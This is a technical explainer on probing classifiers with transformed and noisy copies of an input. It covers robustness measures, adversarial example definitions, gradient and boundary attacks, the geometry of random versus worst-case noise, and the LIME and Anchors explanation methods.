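# Semantic neighbours of an input: probing a classifier with transformations and noise

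## Neighbours, decision boundaries and adversarial examples: the basic ideas

A semantic neighbour of an input is an altered copy that should still mean the same thing. For a photograph, it could be the same picture rotated by ten degrees or with noise added to the background. For a sentence, it could be a paraphrase. Researchers use these copies to study how a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes) behaves near a single input. They run the classifier on the copies, note which ones change its answer, and use the results to explain a prediction, test or protect the model, or attack it.

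It is easy to make changed copies of an input and count the classifier's answers, but harder to know that a copy still means what the original meant. Much of the literature assumes, without checking, that it does.

### The classifier and its boundary

An image classifier might sort small colour photographs into ten classes, such as airplane, bird, cat and dog. If each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, an input x is a list of 3,072 numbers, say between 0 and 1. The classifier gives each class a score, and its prediction f(x) is the class with the highest score. For a picture of a bird, the scores might be 0.80 for "bird", 0.12 for "airplane" and a total of 0.08 for the other eight.

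As we change the picture little by little, the score for "bird" falls and the score for "airplane" rises until the two are equal. The inputs at which the top class changes form the decision boundary. We can't draw this surface in 3,072 dimensions, but we can find points on it by running the classifier. If the classifier labels one picture "bird" and another "airplane", its answer changes somewhere on the straight line between them. We can close in on a point where it changes by repeatedly cutting the line in half and keeping a half whose ends get different labels.

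A tester's options depend on their access to the classifier. With white-box access, the tester sees the parameters and can compute gradients, which give the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on each score. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack more strictly, as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls anything between white-box and black-box gray-box. Some black-box systems return scores, and others return only the label. A tester who gets scores can see "bird" fall from 0.80 to 0.55 long before the label changes, but one who gets only the label can't detect that fall.

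Drawing neighbours requires only black-box access, so it can be used on models too large to analyse internally. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that monitors a classifier as it runs, comparing each new input with all earlier ones instead of generating neighbours. The tool raises an alarm when two similar inputs received different answers. Gupta and colleagues ran it on networks with more than 350 million parameters.

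### Drawing copies and summing up the answers

Most methods share one procedure: choose a rule for making neighbours, draw some, query the classifier on each, and summarise the answers. They differ in the rule and the summary.

In an invented example, a tester makes 20 copies of a bird picture, each rotated by a random angle between −30 and +30 degrees. The classifier still labels 17 of them "bird", but it labels two "airplane", at 19 and 24 degrees, and one "cat", at −27 degrees.

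The agreement rate is the share of neighbours that the classifier puts in the same class as the original, here 17/20 or 85%. Some papers report the complement. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), a study of image classifiers under geometric and semantic changes, calls it the "prediction flip rate", which would be 15% for the bird. *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (Zhong, Tian and Ray, 2020) uses a similar measure, neighbour accuracy, which also counts the original and compares every prediction with the true class. If the classifier got the original right, the bird scores 18/21, or 85.7%. The two measures are always close when the classifier is right about the original, but can differ widely when it is wrong. If it labels the bird and all 20 neighbours "airplane", the agreement rate is 100% and the neighbour accuracy is zero.

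Twenty copies give only a rough estimate of the true agreement rate. With 17 agreements out of 20, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%.

The agreement rate doesn't show how the copies that changed class are distributed. Zhong and colleagues measure this with the Simpson index, λ = Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of copies that land in class k. It equals 1 when every copy lands in one class and falls as the copies spread over more classes. They include the original in the count; for the 20 copies alone, λ = 0.85² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.735. If all three copies that left "bird" had become "airplane", λ would be 0.745, barely higher, because the large majority class dominates the sum. The index is more informative when agreement is low. If only 10 of 20 copies stay "bird" and the other ten all become "airplane", λ is 0.50; if those ten spread evenly over five other classes, it is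 0.30. Zhong and colleagues show a bird picture whose rotated versions a well-trained network put into three different wrong classes, and another bird from the same test set that the network classified correctly under all the same rotations.

A tester can also look for the smallest change that flips the class. In the sample it is 19 degrees, which is only an upper limit because a smaller, untested angle might also flip the class. If the nearest copy below it, at 16 degrees, was still classified as "bird", repeatedly halving the gap will locate a crossing between 16 and 19 degrees, but it won't rule out a narrow range of angles around 5 degrees that the classifier labels "airplane". Formally, the smallest change is the smallest r for which some x′ within distance r of x has f(x′) ≠ f(x). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, average such a distance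 over all inputs and call the result the robustness of the classifier.

These summaries can rank pictures in different orders. For example, a picture whose only failures lie in one thin strip at 2 degrees has a better agreement rate than the bird but a much worse smallest flip.

### Which copies count as neighbours

The neighbourhood is the set of copies that the rule allows. If the tester samples from this set, the neighbourhood also includes the probability of drawing each copy. Testers usually define it in one of two ways.

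One way to define the neighbours of an input x is by distance. An Lp ball of radius ε around x contains every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p determines how the length of a change is measured. L2 is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all 3,072 values. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change in any single value, however many others change too. Turning one pixel from black to white has an L2 length of √3, about 1.73, and an L∞ length of 1. Shifting every value in the picture by 4/255, a barely visible change, has an L2 length of about 0.87 and an L∞ length of 0.016. An L∞ ball of radius 4/255, a common choice in research on photographs, therefore includes the faint shift but excludes the white pixel, whose L∞ length is about 64 times the limit. An L2 ball of radius 2 includes both changes.

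The other way to define neighbours is by transformation, a structured change with a few parameters. "All rotations up to 30 degrees" has one parameter, the angle. Zhong and colleagues use three: an angle within ±30 degrees, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift, each shift up to three pixels. Angles are continuous, so there are infinitely many neighbours and the tester has to sample them. A rotated picture can lie far outside any small Lp ball around the original, because moving the edges greatly changes the pixel values there, although a person still sees the same bird.

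Sampling requires a probability distribution as well as a set of allowed changes. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) includes in its definition a local distribution Pr(· | x) that sets how likely each change is. If the tester of the bird picture drew angles from a bell curve around zero instead of uniformly, fewer copies would be rotated beyond 19 degrees. The agreement rate would probably rise, even though the classifier, the picture and the smallest rotation that flips the label would all be the same.

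### Looking alike, keeping the class, getting the same answer

The true class of x, written c(x), is roughly the label people would give the picture. A neighbour x′ can have three properties that are easy to confuse. It can be similar to x, meaning it lies within the distance or angle that the rule allows. The change can be label-preserving, meaning c(x′) = c(x), whatever the classifier outputs. And the classifier can keep its prediction, meaning f(x′) = f(x). The tester can measure similarity and read off the prediction, but isn't given the true class of x′.

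A small L2 distance from the original input does not guarantee that a neighbour has the same label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways, both with an L2 length of 19. One change replaced the bird with a pineapple, and the other added random noise. An L2 ball of radius 19 around the original photograph contains both changed images.

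An unchanged prediction does not guarantee that the true class is unchanged either. Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes to MNIST's handwritten digits that make people read a different digit. Changing 20 pixels turned one 3 into a 5, but classifiers that had become too insensitive to change still labelled it 3. They also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move the prediction away from the correct digit. Staying within that limit, they altered digits by hand until people gave 88% of them a new label. The network agreed with people on 12% of these digits, and on 60% of the digits altered by an automated version of the procedure. The guarantee was sound, but it covered pictures whose true class had changed.

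A limit of 0.4 allows large changes, and digits are a special case because their classes can differ by only a stroke or two. In newer work on photographs, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined classifiers built to withstand L∞ changes of 4/255 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found that their category boundaries can still differ substantially from human ones.

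An unchanged prediction therefore doesn't show that the meaning is unchanged, and assuming that it does is circular when the purpose is to test the classifier. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (2018), which has a subsection on generating "semantic neighbors", requires copies to be semantically similar to the original and equates this with their all falling into the same class. If the tester of the bird picture applied that rule using the classifier's own predictions, the three copies not classified as "bird" would be excluded, and the remaining 17 would have an agreement rate of 100%. Any classifier would get 100% this way, even one that outputs "bird" for every photograph, in which case all photographs would count as semantic neighbours of one another. The figure of 17 out of 20 is informative about the classifier only if the tester has some other reason to believe that all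 20 copies still show a bird.

Researchers usually assume that a neighbour has the same label as the original input. Zhong and colleagues say they assume this for rotated images, as is standard in this work. Diochnos and colleagues call the general form "truth proximity", meaning that c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ close to x. The assumption is hard to doubt for a bird rotated by 30 degrees, but it needs support for heavier changes.

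A second model could judge which inputs are close in meaning. For one of their tests, Gupta and colleagues run each input through a separate embedding network, which maps it to a point in a space of meanings, and count two inputs as close if their points are close. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance which always puts pictures of the same class nearer than pictures of another class is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. This is because anyone who had such a distance could keep one labelled picture per class, give each new picture the label of the nearest one, and never be wrong. A real embedding will therefore make mistakes. These need not be the same as the tested classifier's mistakes, though two networks that learned from similar data may well share some.

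The remaining option is to ask people. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) had two people judge each generated image, and they could either name its class or reject it as belonging to none. They need the option to reject because a changed copy may no longer belong to any class, as when enough noise is added to a picture of a bird. Automatic checks mostly test whether an image resembles the training data, so they accept a clear picture of the wrong animal.

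### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, within a stated limit, so that the classifier errs. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of an error in use, each comparing the prediction for the changed copy, f(x′), with something different. "Prediction change" compares it with the original prediction, f(x), "corrupted instance" with the true class of the original, c(x), and "error region" with the true class of the copy, c(x′). The definitions coincide if the classifier was right about the original and the change preserved the true class. Otherwise, a changed input can count as adversarial under one definition but not another.

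| Case | Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x) | Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correctly classified bird, turned by 19 degrees, becomes "airplane" | yes | yes | yes |
| Someone alters a 3 into a 5; the prediction stays 3 | no | no | yes |
| Someone alters a 3 into a 5; the prediction becomes 5 | yes | yes | no |
| A bird that came back as "airplane" from the start still does after turning | no | yes | yes |

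Two of the definitions count the classifier's answer of 5 for the altered 3 as a failure, even though it is correct. Diochnos and colleagues work this out exactly for a toy problem with strings of bits. In this problem, the true class is "yes" when ten particular bits are all 1, and the classifier has learned exactly that rule. Its robustness is about 5 by the prediction-change definition, because flipping about five bits is enough on average to change its prediction, but infinite by the error-region definition, because no number of flips can make it wrong.

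They recommend the error-region definition for this reason. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out that labels for the changed inputs are usually unavailable, so they settle for the corrupted-instance definition. They also avoid using prediction change to measure a whole network, since a network that makes the same wrong prediction everywhere would get a perfect score. Most work on adversarial examples relies on a small limit on the size of the change to keep the true class fixed, which is the truth-proximity assumption.

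Sampling neighbours means drawing altered copies of an input by a fixed rule, regardless of how the classifier treats them, and reporting the share that fail. A search for an adversarial example instead uses the classifier's outputs or gradients to look for a single copy that fails, however rare such copies are.

A search therefore tests worst-case robustness, the property that no allowed neighbour changes the prediction. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives its standard form: for every x′ in the Lp ball, the top class at x′ equals the top class at x. A single counterexample disproves this property, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. Sampling estimates probabilistic robustness, the probability that a random neighbour leaves the prediction correct or, in some papers, unchanged. The same picture can do well on one measure and fail the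 other. If one rotation in ten thousand changes the prediction for the bird picture, 20 randomly rotated copies will miss it 99.8% of the time. The tester will then record perfect agreement even though an adversarial example exists.

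## Random noise compared with the worst perturbation, 2013 to 2019

An image classifier can classify a picture correctly despite noise that makes it hard to read, yet misclassify it after a change too faint to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported both facts in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples". Many of their tests used small networks that classify MNIST's handwritten digits, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. They measured the size of a change by its root mean square, roughly the typical change per pixel. Changes of about 0.06, chosen to fool the network, reduced its accuracy to 0%. They also tried Gaussian noise, which adds an independent draw from a bell curve to each pixel. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times the size of the chosen changes, left the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

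The contrast is even sharper when the two kinds of change are nearly the same size. One network misclassified 2.0% of the test digits. Gaussian noise of size 0.06 raised this to 2.2%, while changes of size 0.062 chosen to cause errors raised it to 100%.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the failing inputs might be extremely rare and yet lie close to almost every picture, much as every interval contains a rational number although a random draw from the interval never hits one. Some of their own results fit this badly, because it would be odd for several networks to fail in the same places if each had its own scattering of isolated failures. Changes made for one network also fooled a second network with a different layout 26.2% of the time, against 2.6% for noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1, the rate was 98%, and it was 43% on a network trained on entirely different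 digits.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simpler explanation. They moved an image of a digit further and further along one chosen direction and found that the classifier got it wrong over a long, unbroken stretch of the line. They argued that the failing region is broad and that what matters is the direction of the change. On their account, random noise does little because it hardly moves the image in that direction.

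### How a search finds a failing copy

Most searches for the worst perturbation measure progress with the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's score for the correct class falls. The gradient of the loss shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong class l. This is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum instead. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), in which Carlini and Wagner introduced a stronger attack, gives the sum as c·‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′, l), where x is the original picture, x′ = x + r is the altered copy, and every pixel of x′ stays between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the classifier's output moves towards l. A larger c penalises large changes more heavily, and the attacker tries different values to find the closest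 copy that the classifier assigns to l. Each picture needs a full run of a general-purpose optimiser, which is slow.

Most later attacks instead fix a limit ε on the size of the change and search within it for the change that gives the highest loss. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, gives this as the common definition and notes that the size of a change is only a proxy for how visible it is.

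The cheapest such attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The perturbed image is a corner of the L∞ ball. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misread 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

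A single step relies on the gradient at the original picture, which may no longer point the right way a short distance off. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which for an L∞ limit pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start each run at a random point in the ball and can restart it from others. They also trained networks on the examples PGD found (adversarial training). One of these networks classified the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 values each. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unchanged pictures. With a limit of 8/255, it was 56.1% against the single step, 50.0%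 against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty, so measured robustness was about ten points lower under the strongest search than under the weakest.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether a stronger search would find much worse perturbations by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The final losses were nearly the same every time, although the end points lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but accepted that an isolated point with higher loss could exist.

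Attackers who see only the predicted label can't compute a gradient, but they can search along the decision boundary. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, begin with an image that already fails, such as pure random pixels, and walk it towards the original:

1. Draw a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same, and check that the image still fails.
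2. If it does, take a small step towards the original and check again.
3. Keep the new image if it still fails; otherwise go back to the previous one.

Brendel and colleagues tune the sideways step so that about half of these steps still leave the image misclassified, the share expected near a boundary that is almost flat at that scale. On three networks for ImageNet photographs, this Boundary Attack found smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack but larger ones than DeepFool, another gradient attack. They note that moving away from the original in one random direction also causes a misclassification eventually, but only with changes orders of magnitude larger than those of typical attacks.

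*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) uses random neighbours more efficiently. The attacker finds a boundary point by repeated halving, then draws small random changes around it and notes which copies fail. Averaging these changes, with a plus sign for those that fail and a minus sign for the others, gives an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker steps in that direction, then moves back towards the original by repeated halving. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), the number of random copies grows with the square root of the round number, while the steps shrink in proportion to the remaining distance. *Back in Black* (2021) reports that HopSkipJumpAttack beats the Boundary Attack on MNIST with the same number of queries. *ADBA* (2024) saves further queries by comparing directions without locating the boundary exactly. If a change of a given length causes a failure in one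 direction but not in another, the first direction is better.

A black-box search also draws random neighbours, but unlike a sampler, it uses the classifier's outputs on one batch to decide where to draw the next.

| | Neighbour sampling | Gradient search (single step, PGD) | Boundary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Estimate how often allowed changes cause a failure | Find a failing copy within a fixed limit | Find the failing copy closest to the original |
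| Access | Black-box; labels are enough | White-box | Black-box; labels are enough |
| Queries | One per copy, in any order | One gradient for the single step; one per step and restart for PGD | Many, each depending on earlier answers |
| What is returned | A failure rate, plus any failing copies | The highest-loss copy found | A failing copy, whose distance is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure |
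| What a null result shows | Failures are probably rare under this sampling rule | This search found no failure; others may exist | If it finds no close failure, a closer one may still exist |

### Why the right direction matters so much

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the d pixel values by a weight, adds the results and picks a class by whether the total is above or below zero. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1 and we change each pixel by 0.01, up or down. If each change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, the contributions all add up, and for d = 3,072 the total moves by 30.7. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total typically moves by only 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. Matching the signs to the weights therefore has √d ≈ 55 times the effect of choosing them at random, even though each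 pixel changes by the same amount.

The same factor appears in the distance a picture must move to cross the boundary. A linear classifier's boundary is flat, so the shortest way to it is along its perpendicular, for a distance r. Suppose we instead move a distance t along a random unit vector v. Only the part of v along the perpendicular brings us closer. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average, whichever axes we use. The part along the perpendicular is therefore typically about 1/√d, and t has to be about r√d to reach the boundary.

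Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to cases between the random and the worst. They choose a random subspace with m dimensions, meaning all the combinations of m random directions, and look for the smallest failing change inside it. On average, a fraction m/d of the perpendicular's squared length lies in such a subspace. The change needed is therefore about

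√(d/m) · r

With m = d, the attacker can use every direction and needs a change of only r. With d = 3,072, a change along a single random direction (m = 1) must be about 55 times r, while an attacker who can search about 31 random directions (m = 0.01d) needs only 10 times r. If the nearest failure is at an L2 distance of 0.2, these changes are about 11 and 2 respectively. An almost entirely random change can therefore still do damage if someone can choose a small part of it.

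The theorem gives a range around this value whose width depends on m. The range is narrow for 250 or more random directions but very wide for a single direction. With the constants of Fawzi and colleagues and a boundary between two classes, the change needed along a single random direction lies between 0.31 and 33 times r√d with at least 90% probability. At d = 3,072 this is about 17r to 1,800r, so the factor of 55 gives only the order of magnitude. If the boundary is exactly flat, half of all random lines through the picture cross it within about 82r.

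Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the second half of the theorem assumes a limit on the curvature. Fawzi and colleagues fit the largest possible ball against each point of the boundary, on either side, without letting it cross. The smallest of these balls has radius R, and the curvature is 1/R. A flat boundary has curvature zero because a ball of any size fits. For large m, where the constants are close to 1, the √(d/m) rule still holds to within a modest factor if R is at least about 5(d/m) times r, the distance to the boundary. With m = 0.01d, R must be at least about 500 times r. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, at the 90% level above, R must be more than 16 million times r. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, but we can conclude little from the theorem alone about how a real network responds to purely random noise.

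The evidence that the rule holds for real networks therefore comes from measurements. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 pictures for each, and divided the size of the change needed to alter the classification by the size the rule predicts. With subspaces of 1% of the dimensions, the smallest they measured, the average ratios were close to 1, between 1.04 and 1.10, though individual results on MNIST varied by about a third. For a single random direction they gave only an example, a picture of a cauliflower that the network classified as an artichoke only after they added plainly visible noise. They also built a subspace from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, and a combination of these words too faint to see made a network classify a picture as a pineapple.

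### From a failure rate to a distance

If the geometry is this simple, random copies should reveal how far away the nearest adversarial example is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested this idea. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The part of the noise along any fixed direction, including the perpendicular to the boundary, also has standard deviation σ, regardless of how many pixels there are. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, a noisy copy fails exactly when that part exceeds r. The failure rate is then μ = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. Solving for r gives

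r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If 1% of noisy copies fail at σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and a flat boundary lies at a distance r of about 0.23 from the input. The noise vector has a typical length of σ√d, or about 5.5 for d = 3,072, which is about 24 times as long. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. The large gap between random and worst-case changes comes from the number of dimensions and can occur even if the classifier has no isolated regions of error.

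Reducing the failure rate moves the boundary surprisingly little. With σ still at 0.1, the implied distance is 0.13 for a failure rate of 10%, 0.31 for 0.1%, and 0.48 for one in a million.

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest misclassified input. They plotted the results in groups of 50 pictures, and most lay close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors further away than the formula predicts. PGD may miss the nearest error, so the search could account for some of that deviation.

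The relation is easier to see in individual pictures. For one CIFAR-10 picture, about 1.7% of noisy copies failed at σ = 0.05, which predicts a distance of 0.11 to the nearest failure, and PGD found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues then averaged many of the failing noisy copies. The average was still misclassified but lay only 0.33 from the original, whereas a single noisy copy typically lay 2.8 away. Averaging cancels most of the noise and leaves what the failures have in common, an effect that HopSkipJump also uses.

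The error rate for one wrong class doesn't show how close the other wrong classes are. At σ = 0.08, a network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle, which predicts a boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246. A search aimed at "miniature poodle" found a failure at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction. But a search for any wrong class found an indri, a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

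### Where curvature breaks the relation

A boundary can curve around the picture. For example, a classifier might be right everywhere within a distance of 5.7 from the original and wrong everywhere beyond it. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all noise vectors with σ = 0.1 have lengths close to 5.5, and about 1% are longer than 5.7. The failure rate is still about 1%, but the nearest failure is at a distance of 5.7 instead of 0.23.

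The decision boundary can also curve so that random noise misses nearby errors. If the classifier's only errors lie in a tiny ball at distance 0.1 from the original, noise with a typical length of 5.5 will almost never land there. The tester then sees no failures, even though an adversarial example lies closer than any of the distances above.

Both are extreme inventions, but Ford and colleagues found that a real network, the one Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained on MNIST, breaks the pattern. It kept at least 89% accuracy against every attack they tried with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. But in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to treat each pixel as either ink or paper, which removes small changes but not larger ones. Noise at that level moves about a third of the pixels by more than 0.3,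 the limit used in training.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives one form of the relation that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy copies fails, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. With a 1% failure rate at σ = 0.1, for example, at least half lie within 0.23 of a failure. The inequality does not bound the distance from the original picture to a failure.

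### What it means when no random copy fails

If a tester draws 1,000 noisy copies of an input with σ = 0.1 and none fails, the failure rate under that noise is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound is useful if the noise resembles what a camera will produce, because the tester wants to know how often such noise will cause a failure.

A noise test without failures is weak evidence about adversarial examples. Even assuming a flat boundary, a failure rate below 0.3% shows only that the nearest failure is more than about 0.27 away. A million copies without a failure would raise this distance to about 0.45, but a barely visible shift of 4/255 in every value has a length of 0.87. To rule out failures within that distance using 1,000 copies, the tester would need σ of about 0.32, and the noisy copies would typically lie 17.5 from the original. Without the assumption of flatness, no number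 of clean copies gives a minimum distance, because they could all miss a tiny ball of failures close to the input. Certified radii, developed from 2019, avoid this assumption, but they apply to a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies, not to the original one.

The same arithmetic explains why training on noise helped so little in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment. They trained an MNIST network on pictures with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of gradient-sign examples, compared with 89.4% without the noise and 17.9% after adversarial training. If the boundary is flat, a picture 0.77 away from it will be misclassified under such noise only 0.1% of the time, but a gradient-sign change of 0.25 per pixel can move the picture up to 7 towards the boundary.

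Testing a classifier on randomly perturbed copies of an input can still help reveal when an attack has missed a perturbation that fools it. Some defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, seemed to work because they left attackers without a useful gradient, and later attacks broke them. Ford and colleagues found that none of the failed defences they examined had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have raised doubts early. A lack of improvement in noise is only a warning sign, since the MNIST network did worse in noise yet withstood strong attacks within its perturbation limit.

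These comparisons concern noise that changes thousands of pixels independently. Rotations combined with shifts have only three parameters, and √3 is about 1.7, so random sampling can come much closer to their worst case.

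## Explanations fitted to perturbed copies of one input, from 2016

A failure rate shows how often a classifier changes its answer near an input, but not which parts of the input the answer depends on. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method for estimating which parts matter from perturbed copies of the input. It removes parts of the input, records how the classifier's score changes, and fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the results. LIME needs only black-box access to the classifier.

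Many of LIME's perturbed copies are not semantic neighbours of the input. Deleting "not" from a review can reverse its meaning, so the classifier may be right to change its prediction. LIME treats the change as evidence that the prediction depends on the deleted word, not as an error.

### LIME: a linear model around one prediction

LIME has four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise: words in a text, or patches of similar adjoining pixels in a photograph. A list z′ of ones and zeros records which parts a copy keeps.
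2. Draw random lists, build the copy z for each by leaving out words or greying out patches, and query the classifier for f(z), its score for the class in question.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and L2 distance for images. The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
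4. Fit a linear surrogate g, which adds up one coefficient for each part that the copy keeps.

The best surrogate minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum measures how badly g reproduces the classifier's scores on the copies, with close copies counting most. Ω penalises complexity. Here it is zero if at most K parts have a nonzero coefficient and infinite otherwise, which keeps the explanation short. An exact solution would take too long for large inputs, so LIME first selects K parts with the Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by weighted least squares.

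Our example is the review "Honestly, not bad", with invented scores for "positive". LIME would draw copies at random, but three words allow only seven non-empty copies, so we use each once. With σ = 0.39, a copy missing one word has a weight of 0.80, and one missing two words has a weight of 0.31. We also add a constant to the surrogate.

| Copy | Classifier's score | Weight | Surrogate's score |
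|---|---|---|---|
| honestly not bad | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| not bad | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| honestly bad | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| honestly not | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| honestly | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The best fit is

g = −0.04 + 0.02 · honestly + 0.57 · not + 0.27 · bad

where each word stands for 1 if the copy keeps it and 0 if not. With K = 2, "honestly" drops out and the other two coefficients barely move. The explanation is then that "not" and, less strongly, "bad" support the positive prediction.

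The positive coefficient for "bad" is correct for this sentence, because deleting "bad" lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.40, but it would be misleading for the review "bad food". The surrogate also can't represent that the two words have this effect only together, so its score is too high when only one of them is present. A common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces. Here the weighted R² is 0.69.

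To check whether LIME finds the right features, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words LIME should find. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. It also revealed a flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", a word from the message header that appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism group.

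In another experiment they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so some of the change could have come from a second look at the pictures.

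LIME can only find causes that vary among its perturbed copies of the input. If a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro", greying out one patch after another won't reveal that the sepia tone is the reason, because the remaining patches are still sepia.

### Anchors: a rule that holds on nearly all neighbours

A linear explanation gives no indication of how far from the original it applies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the coefficients with a rule, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive". Two quantities describe a rule A. Its precision is the agreement rate among neighbours that satisfy it:

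prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A)

A rule's coverage is the share of all neighbours that satisfy it. An anchor is a rule that the original input satisfies and whose precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. They prefer the anchor with the highest coverage.

Suppose the seven copies of "Honestly, not bad" are equally likely and a score above 0.5 means "positive". Four copies contain "not", and the classifier labels two of them positive, so the rule "contains 'not'" has a precision of 50%. The same is true of "bad". The rule that requires both words captures the interaction that the linear surrogate missed, and it has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 2/7, or 29%.

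Real inputs have too many possible rules to check them all, so the search starts from an empty rule, which every copy satisfies, and adds one condition at a time. Each round, it uses its queries on the rules that are hardest to rank and keeps the ten most precise. It accepts a rule only when enough sampled neighbours support a precision above τ with high confidence. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing and adapting earlier rules.

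In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, anchors mainly helped people recognise when an explanation didn't apply. The 26 students in the study had to predict a classifier's answers on new cases or say "I don't know". On a task about people's incomes, students who had seen one anchor answered only 43.1% of the cases but were right on all of those, while students who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89.2% and were right on 68.3% of those. After a second explanation, accuracy on this task was 87.4% with anchors and 89.9% with LIME. On a task about reoffending, accuracy was about 98% with both.

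Anchors work poorly close to the decision boundary, where almost any change alters the prediction. A classifier gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000. The rule explaining that prediction needed nine conditions, including his age band, race and occupation, so hardly anyone else would satisfy it.

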